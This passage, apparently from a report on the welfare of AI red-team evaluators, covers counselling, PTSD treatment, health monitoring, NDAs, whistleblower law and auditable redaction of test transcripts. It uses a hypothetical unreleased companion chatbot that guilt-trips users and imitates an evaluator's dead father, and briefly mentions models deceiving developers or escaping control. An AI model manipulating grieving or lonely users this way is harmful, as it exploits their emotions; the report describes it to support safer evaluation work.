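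Counselling could also fail because it is poor. Some employers provide only general or non-clinical services. Moderators have said that they hesitate to describe the material for fear of traumatising the counsellor, and some doubt that what they say will stay confidential. In one study that Brooks and colleagues reviewed, police officers thought their psychologists were underqualified or uncomfortable with the details of cases. Only one study in that review measured the effect of counselling, together with support groups, and it found no significant link with secondary traumatic stress among people who help crime victims. There is therefore almost no evidence on whether counselling helps staff exposed to distressing material.

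For *Content Moderators' Strategies for Coping with the Stress of Moderating Content Online*, Spence, Harrison and colleagues interviewed 11 moderators who see child abuse material. These moderators, too, stressed support from colleagues. This is harder to arrange for evaluators, some of whom work alone at home under an NDA. Pendse and colleagues point out that NDAs normally cover the faults testers find and may not cover how the work made them feel. They suggest groups where testers from different companies can discuss their feelings. A company that wants its contractors to join one should give them written permission, because a freelancer is unlikely to risk a contract on her own reading of an NDA.

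Pendse and colleagues also suggest paying current or former red-teamers to look out for colleagues who need help and direct them to it. The British armed forces have a more formal system, Trauma Risk Management, in which trained peers assess how someone is coping after a traumatic event and refer them if the distress persists. Evaluators can discuss their reactions with a colleague without sharing the transcript, which would expose a second person to the material.

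### Tetris and intrusive images

Intrusive memories often take the form of pictures. Holding a picture in mind uses the same limited mental capacity as a visual task such as turning and placing blocks in the computer game Tetris. Playing while a memory is still forming, or shortly after recalling it, leaves less capacity for the picture, which should then return less often.

In 2018, Lalitha Iyadurai and colleagues reported a trial with 71 people who had come to an Oxford emergency department after a road accident. Within six hours of the accident, half briefly recalled its worst moments and then played Tetris for about 20 minutes. The others kept a written log of what they did in the department. The Tetris group had fewer intrusive memories over the following week, but a month later the researchers found no difference in symptoms between the groups.

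Varsha Ramineni and colleagues (2023) tested a digital version on British intensive care staff who already had intrusive memories from their work, some of them months old. In the fourth week, staff who had received it reported a median of one intrusive memory, compared with ten among those on the waiting list. The staff's situation is closer to an evaluator's, because the events had happened to other people and the distress came from the job. However, people on a waiting list know they have received nothing, which alone can affect what they report.

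Participants in these trials called the image to mind as well as playing Tetris, so a tester who only plays the game at lunch is not using the method that was tested. Because the method targets a mental image, it might suit someone who keeps seeing a scene that a model described, like the Kenyan worker mentioned earlier. The mechanism gives no reason to expect it to relieve guilt, attachment to a chatbot or a false belief.

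### When to refer, and what treatment works

Many people recover without treatment. According to *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Bandelow, 2026), about a third of those who develop PTSD recover within six months and another third within two years. But about 20% to 25% of cases begin more than six months after the event, usually in people who have had milder symptoms in between. If an evaluator is sleeping badly when her contract ends, it is therefore worth contacting her again six months later, and her counselling cover should last at least that long.

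The one-month threshold for diagnosing PTSD is also workable for referral. An evaluator should see a doctor or clinical psychologist if intrusions, avoidance or poor sleep have lasted more than a month and distress her or disrupt her life. She should not wait that long if she is thinking about suicide, cannot function, or has come to believe that a model is conscious and depends on her. Her manager should make the appointment easy to get without judging whether she is ill enough to need it.

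Bandelow's recommendations come from 33 experts who reviewed 234 randomised trials. Among psychological treatments, they found the best evidence for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), particularly the forms that focus on the trauma. The patient describes the event, relives it in imagination and gradually returns to the things she has been avoiding, so that reminders distress her less. CBT reduced symptoms by 0.64 standard deviations more than other active conditions, such as ordinary supportive conversation. After correction for unpublished negative trials, the estimate fell to 0.35, which is still a modest benefit.

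Going over a trauma in detail helps in therapy but has not helped in debriefing, perhaps because the two are used differently. Therapists work with people who already have a disorder, and they return to the memory over a course of sessions. Debriefing usually gives everyone a single session, including the many who would have recovered on their own.

The first-choice drugs for PTSD are the antidepressants fluoxetine, paroxetine, sertraline and venlafaxine. Bandelow does not recommend CBT programmes delivered by computer or phone with little or no therapist contact, because they have not outperformed active controls. An employer should therefore not count a wellness app subscription as providing treatment for PTSD.

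Experts disagree about eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR), in which the patient recalls the trauma while following the therapist's moving fingers. Bandelow's group recommends against it, but it is one of the treatments NICE recommends. If a clinician offers EMDR, one guideline's recommendation against it is not enough reason for an evaluator to refuse.

No treatment works for everyone. The moderator in Barcelona described earlier received both psychological treatment and sertraline, but most of her symptoms persisted. Evaluators may also have problems that PTSD trials do not cover, such as shame at having believed a model or grief at losing contact with one. A clinician can treat any depression or anxiety that comes with these problems, but it is uncertain how well standard therapy works on attachment to a model.

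### Resilience training at TaskUs

Some employers try to prevent illness by training staff to cope. TaskUs, the outsourcing company, gives its moderators regular sessions during paid hours, with a different theme each month. They practise ways of calming the nervous system, for instance, and one theme is visual games like Tetris. Attendance was between 80% and 90%.

In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (2025), the company's researchers followed 311 moderators who were offered this training. All 311 completed a survey in their first three months in the job and another after five to ten months, but only 131 completed a third after 11 to 16 months. The table shows the average scores of those 131.

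| Measure | First survey | Second | Third | p, first to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary traumatic stress (10 to 50) | 20.19 | 20.44 | 21.16 | .255 |
| Burnout (10 to 50) | 16.85 | 17.66 | 18.02 | .022 |
| Satisfaction from helping others (10 to 50) | 45.18 | 44.56 | 43.63 | .004 |
| Resilience (0 to 40) | 35.74 | 35.14 | 34.87 | .034 |

Secondary traumatic stress did not rise significantly, while the other three measures got slightly worse. All the changes were small, at most about a quarter of a standard deviation, and average stress and burnout stayed within the low range in the questionnaire's manual. The researchers take the steady level of secondary traumatic stress as a sign that the programme may protect moderators.

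The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove the training prevented harm, because they had no control group. These moderators might have stayed well without it. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological traits before hiring them, which might account for some of the good scores. The moderators had been in the job for two months on average by the first survey, so their starting scores already included any harm from the first few weeks.

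Nobody knows whether the training works, which weakens the researchers' argument that it would be unethical to withhold it from a control group. TaskUs could also compare two programmes, as the researchers suggest, or let teams start the training in random order. All the researchers work for TaskUs, which has a commercial interest in showing that its moderators are safe.

The missing third surveys are a further problem. The 311 moderators began with an average secondary traumatic stress score of 21.10, and the 131 who completed all three surveys began at 20.19. The average for the other 180 follows from these figures:

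(311 × 21.10 − 131 × 20.19) ÷ 180 = 21.8

The moderators without a third survey were therefore about 1.6 points worse off at the start. The same calculation puts them at 22.3 at the second survey. Between the two surveys, their burnout rose by about 1.4 points, from 18.0 to 19.4, compared with 0.8 points for the 131 who stayed in the study. Those who stayed were in better condition from the start and deteriorated more slowly.

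This can hide a rise in the whole group. A reader who compares the first average for all 311 moderators (21.10) with the third average for the remaining 131 (21.16) will see almost no change. The researchers avoided this mistake in their tests by comparing the same 131 people over time, and found that their scores rose by about one point. That rise may be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 2.7. But nobody knows the third scores of the other 180. If their average had stayed at 22.3, the final average for all 311 would have been 21.8. If it had risen to 24, the final average for all 311 would have been 22.8, and the study would probably have reported an increase in secondary traumatic stress.

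Some of the 180 moderators who did not complete a third survey had joined too late to reach it before the study ended. Others may have quit, or stayed in the job and chosen not to answer. The researchers have no record of which reason applied to whom. Losing late joiners would bias the result little, but losing moderators who left because the work was making them ill would bias it a good deal. The study also included only people who had completed a second survey, so it leaves out anyone who resigned in the first few months.

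Perceived stress is even harder to interpret, because TaskUs added that questionnaire partway through. The average score rose from 11.95 (low) at the first stage to 15.07 (moderate) at the third, but no moderator answered the questionnaire at both stages.

Better-controlled research on resilience training is not encouraging. Brooks and colleagues describe a randomised trial of a 24-week programme for child welfare workers, which did not reduce secondary traumatic stress or burnout, or increase resilience. In another study in their review, an apparent fall in suicidal thoughts among Canadian police and other public safety staff a year after a 13-week course was the result of people dropping out. A red team that runs such a programme can guard against mistaking dropout for improvement by recording why each person missed a survey and asking those who leave to complete one more.

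## Monitoring staff health and protecting what staff say in confidence

TaskUs could see from its surveys how its moderators were doing on average. Someone who runs a red team also needs to notice when one evaluator is getting worse, preferably before she resigns or falls ill. That means asking her about nightmares, guilt and sleep, which few people want to discuss with the person who renews their contract. It is safest for an outside clinician or counselling service to ask the questions, keep the answers, and tell managers only what they need to know to change the work.

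### What the questionnaires measure

Research on staff who deal with distressing material commonly uses two questionnaires, the Professional Quality of Life Scale (ProQOL) and the PTSD Checklist for DSM-5 (PCL-5). Adding a single question about sleep takes little extra time.

| Questionnaire | Length and period | Scoring | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProQOL, version 5 | 30 questions, past 30 days | Three scores, each 10 to 50 | Burnout, secondary traumatic stress and satisfaction from helping others |
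| PCL-5 | 20 questions, past month | 0 to 80 | The symptoms of PTSD listed in DSM-5 |
| Sleep item | One question | Often five points | How well the person thinks she sleeps |

The ProQOL is meant for nurses, social workers and others who help people in distress, and many of its questions mention the people the respondent helps. An evaluator who has spent the week testing a companion chatbot has no such people to answer about, so she may score low on satisfaction simply because the questions don't fit. A provider can reword them, but the published ranges for low, average and high scores then become less trustworthy.

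A score of about 31 to 33 or more on the PCL-5 suggests probable PTSD, though only a clinical interview can establish the diagnosis. The questionnaire covers blame, guilt and shame, so it may pick up some of the distress of a tester who has played a villain. But respondents have to answer with a very stressful experience in mind, and a tester may not think that a month of flattery from a model counts as one.

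Most people will probably answer a question about sleep more readily than one about flashbacks, and poor sleep often accompanies depression, anxiety and PTSD. It can also have other causes, such as a new baby, so a report of poor sleep is only a reason to ask how the person is doing.

These measures miss attachment and self-doubt. A provider could cover them with a few plain questions, such as whether the evaluator has opened the test model outside work or feels she owes it something. Nobody has validated questions like these. The provider can use the answers to start a conversation, but adding them up into a score would make no sense.

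Evaluators can also monitor themselves for signs of stress. Pendse and colleagues describe a method for photojournalists called BEEP (behaviour, emotions, existential thinking and physicality). Each person writes down how stress usually affects her in these four areas. She might drink more, cry easily, question the point of journalism or feel nauseous. When she notices these signs again, she cuts back her exposure. She can keep the list at home, where her employer won't see it. However, the method relies on her own judgement, which may be impaired, especially if a model has charmed her.

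### When to ask, and what to do about a high score

Testers should answer the first round of questions before their first session. Without this baseline, nobody can tell whether a tester who sleeps badly already did so before using the chatbot. Only the provider should see the baseline, or it becomes the kind of screening test discussed earlier.

Both of the longer questionnaires ask about roughly the past month, so weekly repeats would mostly cover the same days. It might work to repeat them one month after the first session, then every three months, at the end of the contract and six months later, since some PTSD begins late. The sleep question can be asked every week or two. This timetable is a judgement, because no published study has compared schedules for evaluators. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 7 of 67 content workers had no access to health monitoring.

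A high score should prompt the provider to phone the evaluator and offer an appointment. It should not affect her pay, assignments or contract renewal. The questionnaire cannot show whether the job caused her symptoms or whether they make her worse at it. Staff, like job applicants, may also hide symptoms that count against them. Suppose 8 of 40 evaluators score above the cutoff, and a manager takes one of them off a well-paid project. If four of the eight hide their symptoms the next time, the rate falls from 20% to 10% even though nobody has recovered, and the manager may believe conditions have improved.

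The provider can help the employer protect evaluators without disclosing their individual scores. With an evaluator's permission, the provider can ask her manager to change her work without giving the reason, for example by saying that she should not play bereaved users for six weeks. The provider can also report hazards. If most people on one large project sleep badly, it can tell the employer without identifying them, and the employer should examine the project. These measures address much of the objection one could raise, that an employer who never sees individual scores cannot protect anyone and may even be avoiding knowledge that would make it liable.

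### How an average can expose one person

Suppose that the provider gives managers only the team's average. In March, five evaluators average 20 on the PCL-5. A sixth joins, and in April the average is 22. If the other five have not changed, anyone who has both reports can work out the newcomer's score:

(6 × 22) − (5 × 20) = 132 − 100 = 32

That is around the cutoff for probable PTSD. A manager now has a fair idea of whether a new colleague has flashbacks, even though the manager would never ask her about them.

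This calculation assumes that the others' scores stayed the same. If each of them rose by one point, the newcomer scored 27, and if each rose by two, she scored 22. The manager cannot tell which is true but may treat her as ill anyway, so a wrong inference can hurt her as much as a correct one. The provider would hide little by rounding both averages to whole numbers, because her score must still lie between 27 and 37 if the others' scores have not changed.

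Using an outside provider keeps individual scores off the company's systems, but the company may still be able to work out one person's score from group averages. Survey firms often refuse to report on groups below a minimum size, commonly five or ten people, which isn't enough by itself. If twelve evaluators average 21 and the eleven who are employees average 20, the only contractor scored (12 × 21) − (11 × 20) = 32, although both groups have more than ten members. The minimum therefore has to apply to the people who are in one reported group but not another, as well as to the groups themselves.

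Reporting less often also helps, because several people will usually have joined or left between reports, so subtracting one report's figures from the next gives only a mixture of their scores. A team of six that cannot be combined with a larger group should get no figures, only the provider's advice on workload and material.

Employers can wait six months for a report as long as evaluators get help promptly. The provider should contact anyone with a worrying score within days, which is impossible if the survey is fully anonymous. Zhang and colleagues protected their respondents well by not asking who employed them and by collecting contact details for the gift cards in a separate survey. With the same design, a provider would know that someone on the team had a worrying score but could not identify that person to offer help.

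### When moderators stopped trusting their counsellors

Pendse and colleagues report that many moderators are reluctant to speak openly to the counsellors they are offered because they fear their employer will learn what they say. A dispute at Facebook's offices in Austin, Texas, shows how this fear can spread.

The Intercept (2019) published a letter from about a dozen moderators who worked for Accenture, an outsourcing company. They alleged that a manager had pressed a licensed counsellor to reveal what an employee had said in a session. When the counsellor cited confidentiality, the manager reportedly replied that there was none because this was not a clinical setting. The counsellor refused again and later resigned over the incident, according to moderators who spoke anonymously. In the letter, the moderators also accused a more senior manager of applying the same pressure.

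Accenture called the allegations inaccurate. Facebook did not believe that anyone had breached an employee's privacy, but said it had used the episode to re-emphasise its training. It is still unclear what the managers wanted to know. A health-care lawyer told The Intercept that the incident as described probably did not violate HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

Even if the companies were right, the counselling had lost some of its value. The letter urged colleagues to stop seeing the counsellors until Facebook affirmed that sessions were confidential, because managers might use what staff said there to dismiss them. Pendse and colleagues recommend clearly separating the employer from the support provider and being open about how confidential the support is. Before the first session, the contract with the provider should state that confidentiality applies in any setting and whatever the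 counsellor's job title, since counsellors may be called something else, as in Austin, where they were known as "wellness coaches".

Attendance can also reveal who is seeking counselling. One source said that moderators in Austin could see a counsellor only if their productivity was high enough that day, a rule that managers could hardly enforce without knowing who was asking. Evaluators need to be able to book private time without giving a reason. The provider should bill for total hours rather than named appointments.

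### What the law lets an employer see

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health information as a special category of data, which employers may use only under listed exceptions, such as meeting a duty under employment law. An employee's consent is a weak basis for using it, because regulators doubt that she can freely refuse her employer. An occupational doctor will normally tell the employer whether an employee is fit for the work and what adjustments she needs, but not her diagnosis or what she told the doctor. Member states add their own rules on professional secrecy.

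Britain has kept largely the same rules since it left the EU. If an employer there asks an employee's own doctor for a report, the employee can ask to see it before the employer does.

In the United States, protection depends more on who holds the information. HIPAA covers health plans and most clinics and therapists, but not a company in its role as an employer. The Americans with Disabilities Act fills part of this gap for employees, but not for independent contractors. Under the Act, an employer must keep the medical information it collects in separate, confidential files and may tell supervisors only about necessary restrictions or accommodations. It also needs a business justification to require staff to answer questions that are likely to reveal a disability. The PCL-5 probably contains such questions, so an American employer has a legal reason to make the questionnaire voluntary.

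Counsellors cannot promise complete secrecy when a life is in danger. HIPAA lets a therapist disclose information to someone who can prevent a serious and imminent threat, and many US states require therapists to act if a patient threatens an identifiable person. Under British guidance, doctors may disclose information without consent when other people face a risk of death or serious harm, but they should usually respect a refusal from an adult who can make her own decisions and endangers only herself. The GDPR allows the use of health information to protect the life of someone who cannot consent, such as someone unconscious. Beyond that, national laws in the EU determine when a therapist may disclose what a patient says.

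In most of these situations, the right person to tell is a doctor, the emergency services or the potential victim, and rarely the line manager. An evaluator should be told the limits of confidentiality in her first session, before she says anything they might apply to.

### Secrecy and isolation

An evaluator's NDA may make her afraid to talk to family and friends about a bad day at work, as most people do. The journalist Casey Newton interviewed a dozen current and former Phoenix employees of Cognizant, a Facebook contractor. All of them had signed agreements that barred them from discussing their work for Facebook or even acknowledging that Facebook was the client. They described pressure not to talk about the emotional toll even with loved ones, which left them more isolated and anxious.

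The agreements were meant to keep angry users from tracing the moderators, and to keep moderators from leaking users' personal information. AI laboratories have further reasons for secrecy. An attack that still works is useful to anyone who wants to misuse the model, test questions lose their value once they leak into training data, and rivals would like to know about unreleased products. These are good reasons to protect methods, unfixed faults and product plans, but not to stop testers from telling their partners that they have had a terrible week.

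Some people keep quiet to spare their families, so a less restrictive NDA would not end the isolation. One participant in Zhang and colleagues' study said that seeking support at home exposed loved ones to "second-hand smoke".

What an evaluator may say depends on her contract and on where she works. The table gives a rough guide for a typical NDA.

| Listener | Usually low risk | Needs permission or legal protection |
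|---|---|---|
| Partner | Mood, sleep, hours, the general kind of material | The product, the prompts, what an unreleased model did |
| Therapist | The same, and enough about a session to explain the distress | Technical steps the therapist does not need |
| Colleague at another laboratory | Feelings and ways of coping | Anything useful to a competitor or attacker |
| Regulator | Suspected breaches of the law, in most places | Dangers that break no law |
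| Journalist | What is already public | Almost everything else |

An NDA may have no written exception for therapy. A company would gain little from suing over a counselling session, but a worried contractor cannot be sure it won't sue. Talking to colleagues at the same company is usually easier. In the United States, most employees who are not supervisors have a legal right to discuss pay and working conditions with each other, but independent contractors do not.

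### When the distress is the finding

Pendse and colleagues' idea of support groups for testers from different companies depends on testers being able to discuss their feelings, which NDAs may not cover, without revealing their findings, which NDAs typically do cover. This is possible for many kinds of distress. For example, a tester who says "I spent the day being someone vile, and I was good at it" reveals nothing about a product.

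Suppose that an unreleased companion chatbot responds to any mention of a dead relative by offering to pass on messages from that person. The evaluator who plays Walter lets slip a mention of her late father's fish soup, and the chatbot answers in her father's voice that he is proud of her. For a week she half believes it and keeps rereading the line in the transcript. Then she feels ashamed. She can tell a support group that she feels foolish and sad, but the group can do little to help because she can't describe what upset her without revealing her confidential finding.

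A tester could leave out the details and tell her friends that a program had pretended to be someone she had lost, and that she had wanted it to be true. They would understand. But she would still be disclosing what a model does, which an NDA covering all outputs would forbid. If testers from rival companies were in the room, one of them might also guess whose model it was.

In a case like this, it works better to base what she may say on who is listening and how much detail they need. She can tell her therapist everything, since the therapist owes her confidentiality. She can tell her partner and the support group a version that omits the company, the product and the prompts. The company would need to agree to this in writing, because Pendse and colleagues present their reading of NDAs only as a possibility, and no court has to accept it.

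### Reporting a danger

The same evaluator may conclude that the chatbot will hurt bereaved users and that her managers do not intend to fix it. Staff sometimes feel that their warnings are ignored. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that some OpenAI staff had warned that model tests were poorly supervised, but that executives put the release schedule first.

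If she works in California, she might look to SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models whose whistleblower rules took effect in January 2026. The rules protect "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their contracts can't stop them from disclosing serious dangers to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a person with authority over them (FindLaw has the text). Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that employers must explain these rights to staff in writing every year and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report.

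SB 53 would probably not cover the evaluator's finding. The danger must result from a "catastrophic risk", which Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* gives as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons such as biological ones, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime autonomously, or escaping control. Manipulation is not on this list, and a chatbot that harms thousands of lonely people one at a time does not harm them in a single incident.

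LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies further gaps that particularly affect red-teamers. The law does not protect contractors or outside companies that provide evaluations, though some long-term contractors might persuade a court that they count as employees. A model deceiving its developer can count as a critical safety incident, but not if this happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour, which is where a red-teamer is most likely to see it. The law also does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press.

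An employee in California is better protected if she reports to a government agency what she reasonably believes is a breach of the law, including SB 53 itself. If the company punishes her for reporting, she can sue for damages, and the rules on proof favour her. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which LawAI considers far too small to deter a large developer. LawAI also notes that companies are not explicitly barred from trying to identify people who report anonymously. In a red team of five, a mention of dead relatives in a report might be enough to identify its author.

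No federal law is written specifically for AI whistleblowers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a bill, still a proposal in August 2026, that would protect AI companies' employees when they report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety, even if the company had broken no law. Its sponsor has since proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. For now, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets both employees and contractors disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law, but it does not guarantee that they keep their jobs.

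European law is more useful in cases of manipulation. The EU's whistleblower directive covers the self-employed, volunteers and people who work for subcontractors, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. The evaluator could therefore report the chatbot under the directive if she had reasonable grounds to believe it broke the Act's ban on manipulative practices. The directive protects her if she goes to the press, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the public faces an imminent danger.

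In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects employees and many agency workers and contractors when they disclose information, if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and shows, for example, a danger to even one person's health. A contract cannot remove this protection. Disclosures to journalists must meet stricter conditions than disclosures to a regulator.

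### An NDA that permits care and lawful reporting

A company does not have to wait for legislators, because it can write into its own NDA what the law leaves out. A lawyer in each country would have to check the wording, but the clause could contain these elements:

1. The evaluator may tell doctors, therapists and lawyers whatever they need to know to help her, including what the model said.
2. She may tell her partner, friends and support groups how the work affects her and describe the material in general terms, without naming the product or explaining how to reproduce a fault.
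3. She may discuss pay, hours, exposure and support with anyone, including a union.
4. She may report a suspected breach of the law, or a serious danger to the public, to any competent authority without asking or informing the company. This applies to contractors and volunteers as well as employees.
5. The company lists what must stay secret, such as unreleased products, users' data and attacks that still work, and says when each restriction ends.
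6. The company will not try to identify anyone who reports anonymously.
7. No pay, shares or future work depend on giving up these rights.

The third element addresses a complaint by the Communications Workers of America, which wants data workers to be able to organise without fear of breaching restrictive NDAs. The fourth goes beyond current law in most places, and companies may resist it because people disagree about what counts as a serious danger. A company could reduce false alarms by requiring staff to have reasonable grounds for their concern, as most whistleblower laws do.

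The seventh matters most when someone leaves. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A freelancer hoping for another two-week contract has far less money at stake but may be no freer to speak.

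## Keeping transcripts confidential and findings open to audit

Even a generous NDA gives an evaluator little control over what a transcript reveals about her. In the Walter session, the transcript that records the chatbot's two guilt-trips also mentions the fish soup her father used to make. If the company reports that its companion chatbot uses guilt in 5% of test conversations, an outsider checking that figure has to read some of the conversations, including the evaluator's side, because a reply that looks cruel may have been a fair answer to a cruel question. Any lines the company removes to protect someone leave the outsider with less evidence to check.

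### Five interests in one transcript

People who disagree about a redaction often have different interests in mind. Five of them matter most.

| Interest | Example from a test transcript | Redaction that protects it |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's privacy | A family recipe, a moment of anger, her way of writing | Replace true details with general ones |
| Other people's privacy | A sister's illness, a colleague's name | Remove names and traceable facts |
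| The company's secrets | The name of an unreleased model, its hidden instructions | Use a codename and keep the instructions from competitors |
| Preventing misuse | A prompt that reliably makes a model run a scam | Keep the working prompt from the public |
| Checking the findings | The model's exact words and what prompted them | None |

Redaction can often protect privacy without hiding what an auditor needs to see. If a redactor replaces the fish soup with "a family dish", the auditor can still see that the chatbot asked what Walter's late wife used to cook, and how it used the answer. Sometimes the private detail is part of the finding, for instance when a chatbot brings up a bereavement every time the user tries to leave. The redactor must then keep the bereavement and remove whatever makes it traceable, such as a date or the name of a hospital.

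A company can also cite privacy or safety to withhold a conversation when its real worry is bad publicity. If the chatbot imitated an evaluator's dead father, for example, the company might withhold the whole conversation to protect her privacy. It could protect her just as well by removing the private details and leaving the impersonation in, or it could ask her, since she may want people to know. The company might also call a conversation too dangerous to publish when a con artist would learn nothing from it, such as one in which the chatbot remarks that a user's daughter only calls out of duty.

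NASA changed its stated reason for keeping a pilot survey secret. In the early 2000s, the agency paid for telephone interviews with about 24,000 pilots about hazards such as near-collisions. When the Associated Press asked for the results, NASA refused, saying they could damage public confidence in the airlines and hurt their business. Members of Congress objected, and at the end of 2007 NASA published a heavily redacted version, this time citing the need to protect the pilots' anonymity, which was a legitimate concern.

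### One transcript, from session to deletion

A record system can serve all five interests tolerably well, though each part of it can fail.

With pseudonymisation, each evaluator works under a code, and someone outside the testing team keeps the list that links codes to names. This protects her if a stranger finds one transcript, but if she uses the same code for a year, someone with all her transcripts can combine the personal details she revealed in them. In 2006, AOL published the web searches of about 650,000 users, replacing each user's name with a single number. New York Times reporters used one user's searches to identify her as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. Using a new code for each project limits how many transcripts can be linked.

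Writing style is harder to hide. *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) showed that software could pick the author of anonymous blog posts from 100,000 candidates in more than 20% of cases. A manager with five evaluators can recognise them without software, from habits such as never using capitals or working on Tuesdays. Rewriting K7's messages in a neutral style would hide her identity but would also change what the model was responding to. It is more practical to control who reads the messages, and an auditor who has never met K7 is a safer reader than the manager who renews her contract.

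K7's answers about sleep and guilt go to the outside health provider and stay out of the test log. Small administrative details can undo this separation. The third condition of the stopping rule used for Walter is that the evaluator has typed something true about her own life, so anyone who reads that the session ended "under the third condition" learns that the soup, or something near it, was real. The working log can record only that the session ended under the rule, while the sealed original gives the condition. A two-week gap in K7's sessions may also reveal sick leave, so the working log should give only the month of each session.

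At the end of the session, software computes a hash of the transcript. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same text always produces the same string, but changing even a comma produces a very different one. Nobody has published a practical way to find two texts that produce the same string. The company sends the hash to an outsider the same day and restricts access to the original transcript. If an employee later deletes a guilt-trip from the transcript, its hash will no longer match the one the outsider holds.

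Hashing cannot reveal changes someone made before the hash existed, or a bad session that nobody hashed. The software should therefore number each session before it begins, so that a missing transcript leaves a gap in the sequence.

A redacted copy will not match the original's hash either, because its text is different. The team can solve this by hashing each message separately:

1. The software attaches a long random number to each message and hashes the two together.
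2. It then hashes the complete list of message hashes, and the company deposits this final hash with the outsider.
3. When a redactor removes a message, the auditor receives the hash of that message in place of its text.
4. The auditor recomputes the hashes of the messages she can read, using their random numbers, and inserts the hashes of the missing ones. She then checks that the result matches the deposited hash.

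If the hashes match, nobody has altered the messages the auditor can read or dropped one. The random numbers are needed because some messages are easy to guess. Without them, a curious colleague could hash "goodnight" and a few hundred other likely phrases until one matched. A hash of the evaluator's name is a poor code for the same reason, since anyone with the staff list can hash all five names. But if the redactor changes two words in a message, the auditor can't verify the rest of that message. Hashing each sentence separately reduces this loss.

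Making the redacted copy takes human judgement, because software can find names and phone numbers but can't distinguish a true recipe from an invented one. K7 can, so she marks the true details straight after the session. This takes a few minutes and spares a colleague from reading the conversation to find them. She might overlook something, or mark an exchange as private because she handled it badly, so a second person should check the marked passages.

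The redactor logs each removal, with its position, its approximate length, the interest it protects and who approved it. The reason given should be more specific than "confidential" without revealing what the redaction was meant to hide, as "evaluator's bereavement" would. When METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. A company can keep two logs, a public one that counts the removals under each interest and a full one for the auditor. Someone independent should also compare the redactions with the original. In its review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw the unredacted text and judged the redactions, including their scope and justification.

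Different readers then get different versions.

| Reader | Sees | Does not see |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Totals, grading rules, short extracts that evaluators have approved | Full transcripts |
| Vetted researchers | Redacted transcripts | Working attacks, company secrets |
| The auditor | Redacted transcripts with the attacks, and removed lines if she needs them | Evaluators' names |
| The record-keeper | Sealed originals and the list of names | Welfare notes |

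K7's manager needs the grades and the model's replies, but seldom her side of the conversation.

Tiered access depends as much on habits as on software. METR (2026), which handles unreleased models from several companies, uses six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers evaluating a model can generate or read its outputs, and staff refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda" even when both speakers know which model it is. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and the organisation logs slips and near-misses. Its list of easy mistakes includes putting sensitive names in calendar entries, which can appear on displays outside meeting rooms, and confirming that one does not have access to something, which reveals information by exclusion. A red team can also reveal information by exclusion. If four of five evaluators let researchers read their full transcripts,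 everyone on the team can guess that the fifth evaluator's transcripts contain something private.

Each organisation with access to transcripts is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally exposed. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. An auditor who reads transcripts on the company's premises, or on a machine that can't export them, creates fewer copies to steal.

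Each part of the record needs a deletion date. The company can delete the list of names first, once the audit is over and nobody needs to question K7. It can delete the sealed originals once the period for disputing the findings has ended, while the redacted copies may be useful for years. The EU's code of practice asks companies to keep documentation of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. A description of methods and results can meet that need without including anyone's personal details. If K7 later regrets one message, the company can erase its text and random number but keep its hash, so that the rest of the transcript can still be verified.

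Deletion is incomplete if copies remain in backups, a colleague's email or training data. Companies turn red-team prompts into automated tests, as OpenAI did with prompts written to attack DALL-E 3, and a private detail could pass into the new tests unnoticed. Courts can also prevent deletion. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. An honest consent form therefore includes the planned deletion date and a warning that a court could delay it.

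### Rereading 150 of 2,000 transcripts

A company has sealed 2,000 transcripts and labelled 100 of them, or 5%, as containing guilt-trips. The auditor waits until the company has deposited all the hashes, and only then draws 150 transcript numbers at random. The company prepares redacted copies of those 150 and doesn't have to redact the other 1,850. The auditor grades each copy by the company's written rules without seeing the company's labels, then compares her labels with the company's.

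Suppose she finds no errors. If 2% of all the labels were wrong, the chance that a random 150 would include none of the wrong ones would be about:

0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

That is one chance in twenty, so she can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 2%. For any large sample without errors, dividing 3 by the number of transcripts checked gives nearly the same limit. One error among the 150 would raise the limit to about 3.1%, and three would raise it to about 5.1%.

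A 2% error rate amounts to 40 transcripts, a large number compared with the 100 in which the company reported guilt-trips. If the graders missed guilt-trips in all 40, the true rate would be 7% instead of 5%. The auditor's certificate should give that range as well as the error rate.

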